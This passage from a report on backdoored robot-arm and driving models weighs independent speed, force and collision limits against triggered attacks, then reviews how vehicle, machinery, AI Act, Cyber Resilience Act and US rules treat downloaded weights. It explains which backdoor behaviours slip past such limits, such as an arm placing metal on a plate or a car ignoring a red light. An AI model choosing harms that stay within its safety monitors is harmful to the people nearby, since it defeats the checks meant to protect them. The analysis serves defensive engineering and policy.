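gap = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + arm's speed × reaction time + arm's stopping distance

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, and the controller takes 0.1 seconds to react. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that stops in 0.3 seconds needs a gap of about 0.89 metres. At a quarter of that speed, braking at the same rate, it needs about 0.31 metres. The slower arm can work much closer to people, but each movement takes four times as long, and this lost output is the main ongoing drawback of a strict speed limit.

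Such a controller can stop a backdoor from swinging the arm hard into someone. It would not stop the arm from putting a fork on a plate in Rathbun and colleagues' microwave scene. The arm could do this slowly and gently, without touching anything else, and the harm would come later, when someone switched on the microwave. To prevent it, the controller would have to recognise metal and determine where the plate was going. That would probably require another learned model, with its own supplier. Keeping metal objects out of the arm's reach would be simpler.

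The same problem arises in driving. A car's stopping distance is roughly

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

If a backdoor trigger makes the driving policy accelerate towards a stationary queue, an independent radar and brake controller can detect the shrinking gap and stop the car in time. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 18 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

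Suppose the trigger makes the policy ignore a red light. The junction looks clear and the car is within the speed limit, so the controller does not intervene. If a crossing car then emerges from behind a parked lorry 10 metres ahead, the controller brakes too late, and the backdoored car reaches the other car's path at about 38 km/h. To prevent this, the controller would need to detect the red light without relying on the policy.

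| Behaviour after the trigger | Would the limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| Arm swings at a person | Yes, if separate sensors detect the person |
| Arm presses too hard on an object | Yes, with a force limit |
| Arm lets go of what it is holding | No |
| Arm puts metal on a plate for the microwave | No |
| Car accelerates towards a queue | Usually |
| Car ignores a red light at a clear junction | No |

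Limits work best against backdoors that make a robot move erratically, as BadVLA does. They are weaker against targeted backdoors, because an attacker who knows the limits can choose a harmful task that stays within them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that physical limits help. Liu and colleagues note that many attacks change a model's text but fail on the robot, sometimes because collision constraints block them. But nobody appears to have published a test of a backdoored VLA running behind independent speed, force and collision limits. The case for these limits rests mainly on ordinary engineering, which is good evidence that they work against the harms they are designed to prevent.

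### What the rules require

As of December 2026, none of the rules discussed here explicitly requires makers of cars or industrial robot arms to check downloaded weights for backdoors. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers vehicle cybersecurity. The EU's AI Act, Machinery Regulation and Cyber Resilience Act address different parts of the problem, and a US rule restricts connected-vehicle software from China and Russia.

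| Rule | When it applies | Who is responsible | Does it cover downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | July 2024 in the EU | Vehicle manufacturer | Probably, if weights count as software |
| AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Yes, but not directly in cars or machinery |
| Machinery Regulation | January 2027, with AI requirements due by August 2028 | Machine manufacturer | Unclear |
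| Cyber Resilience Act | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for most duties | Product manufacturer | Unclear, and it excludes cars |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Model year 2027 for software | Carmaker or importer | Unclear |

### Vehicles under UN Regulation No. 155

The July 2024 date comes from driftsys' *UN-R155*, a short reference entry, and is consistent with the regulation's transitional provisions. To get a new type of vehicle approved, the manufacturer must identify and manage risks from its suppliers and consider every threat on a long list, which includes hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". A backdoored driving model fits that description well, although the regulation never mentions AI models or weights. The only remedy listed for this threat is to follow best practice in developing software and hardware.

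The regulation is easier to apply to a paid supplier than to a free download. A manufacturer has to show how it manages its dependence on "contracted suppliers", but a research group that posts a checkpoint on a hub has no contract with the manufacturer. The general duty to manage supplier risks still applies without a contract. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval and that they must pass security requirements on to suppliers. A carmaker can't impose requirements on a model's anonymous publisher, so it would have to manage the risk itself or choose another model.

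Approval tests are unlikely to find a backdoor if the testers don't know its trigger. Manufacturers' duties after approval may be more useful. They must monitor vehicles on the road, keep data that would help investigators reconstruct an attack, and report to the authority at least once a year. If a backdoor caused several odd accidents, investigators might use those data to find the object that the accidents had in common. Knowing the trigger would make the model much easier to repair.

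### The AI Act and machinery

Article 15(5) of the AI Act addresses the problem most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures against the manipulation of pretrained components, which it calls model poisoning, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

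But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. Most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly to products whose safety laws are listed in Section B of its first annex. EU vehicle-approval laws were already listed there, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery there from Section A.

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and makes the manufacturer responsible for a machine's safety. Its general requirements cover malicious interference with control systems but do not mention pretrained models. The European Commission must now add AI requirements that reflect Article 15 of the AI Act, so they will probably cover poisoned pretrained components. These requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety body, notes that harmonised AI standards under the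 regulation are not yet available, though its essential safety requirements still apply.

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models, so an open VLM such as Qwen3-VL would probably be covered, while an open policy made only for robot arms might not be. The European Union left Article 25 off the list of provisions that the new machinery requirements must reflect, so a maker of robot arms could have to guard against model poisoning without a matching right to information from its supplier.

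Independent safety limits may also affect a policy's legal status. Under the amended AI Act, a part of a product counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, even if the part has no safety function. A manufacturer might argue that a policy behind strict limits can't cause such danger and so needs less scrutiny, but the example of the fork on the plate is a good reason to doubt this.

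There is still no agreement on what counts as an adequate defence. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the Act as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and examines how hard this may be to implement given the state of machine-learning research. A draft European standard, described in iTeh's *prEN 18282*, is meant to set objective criteria for judging defences, including those against model poisoning. Since no test can certify every model as clean, these criteria will probably have to rely partly on records and procedures.

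### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include many robots. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. They must take due care when they build third-party components into a product, including free and open-source ones, and keep a list of the product's main software components.

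The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, without specifying whether a file of weights qualifies. A manufacturer could argue that weights are data, while a regulator could answer that the product cannot work without them. Recital 77 of the AI Act, which DATUREX also reproduces, supports a broad reading because it includes data poisoning among the risks that manufacturers of high-risk AI products should consider in their Cyber Resilience Act risk assessments. The recital doesn't mention poisoned pretrained models, but data poisoning is only an example of the risks it covers.

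### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

The US Commerce Department issued its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025, and it took effect on 17 March. From model year 2027, it bars carmakers and importers from knowingly selling passenger vehicles in the United States if the software for automated driving or for communication with the outside world comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction.

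The rule was not written with downloaded weights in mind, and it could be difficult to apply to models like Alpamayo 1. NVIDIA is an American company, but the code it released contains a language model derived from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, so it is unclear whether Alibaba would count as a supplier of the driving software. The rule exempts software developed before 17 March 2026 if no Chinese or Russian company alters it afterwards. This exemption would probably cover a model based on Qwen3-VL but not one based on a later Qwen release.

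An exemption for open-source software may not help either. It requires the complete human-readable source code to be available, and public weights often come without the training code and data. A company also loses the exemption if it modifies open-source software for its own products and doesn't share the result, and a carmaker that fine-tunes a public VLM normally wouldn't share it.

### Is country of origin a useful guide?

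The argument for considering a supplier's country is strongest when the buyer fears an attack by a government. The Commerce Department was concerned that China and Russia can compel companies to cooperate. A government may also want to disable many vehicles at once, while a criminal might gain little from doing so. A buyer can usually find out where a company is based, but nobody can reliably tell whether its model's weights contain a backdoor.

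On the other hand, a backdoor needs only one person with access to the weights, and a dishonest employee or an intruder could be anywhere. The malicious files that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face came from uploaders, not well-known companies whose nationality a buyer could check. Country labels also mean less once a model has passed through several hands. Fu and colleagues' results show that a student model trained by a foreign teacher model can acquire the teacher's backdoor, even though it may contain none of the teacher's weights. Rathbun and colleagues' attack could begin with a local supplier of recordings and an untampered world model.

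A team that excluded Chinese backbones would have to give up or rebuild τ0-VLA, VLAct and Alpamayo 1, which all contain models from the Chinese Qwen family. No behavioural backdoor has been documented in a public robot or driving checkpoint from any country, so teams have no record of incidents to help them judge whether the exclusion would be worthwhile.

Buyers can reasonably consider a supplier's country if its government is likely to target them, as it might an army or a large operator of driverless taxis. The supplier's country is much less useful for clearing a model. Weights from a friendly country can still contain a backdoor, so their origin is a poor reason to drop safety limits.
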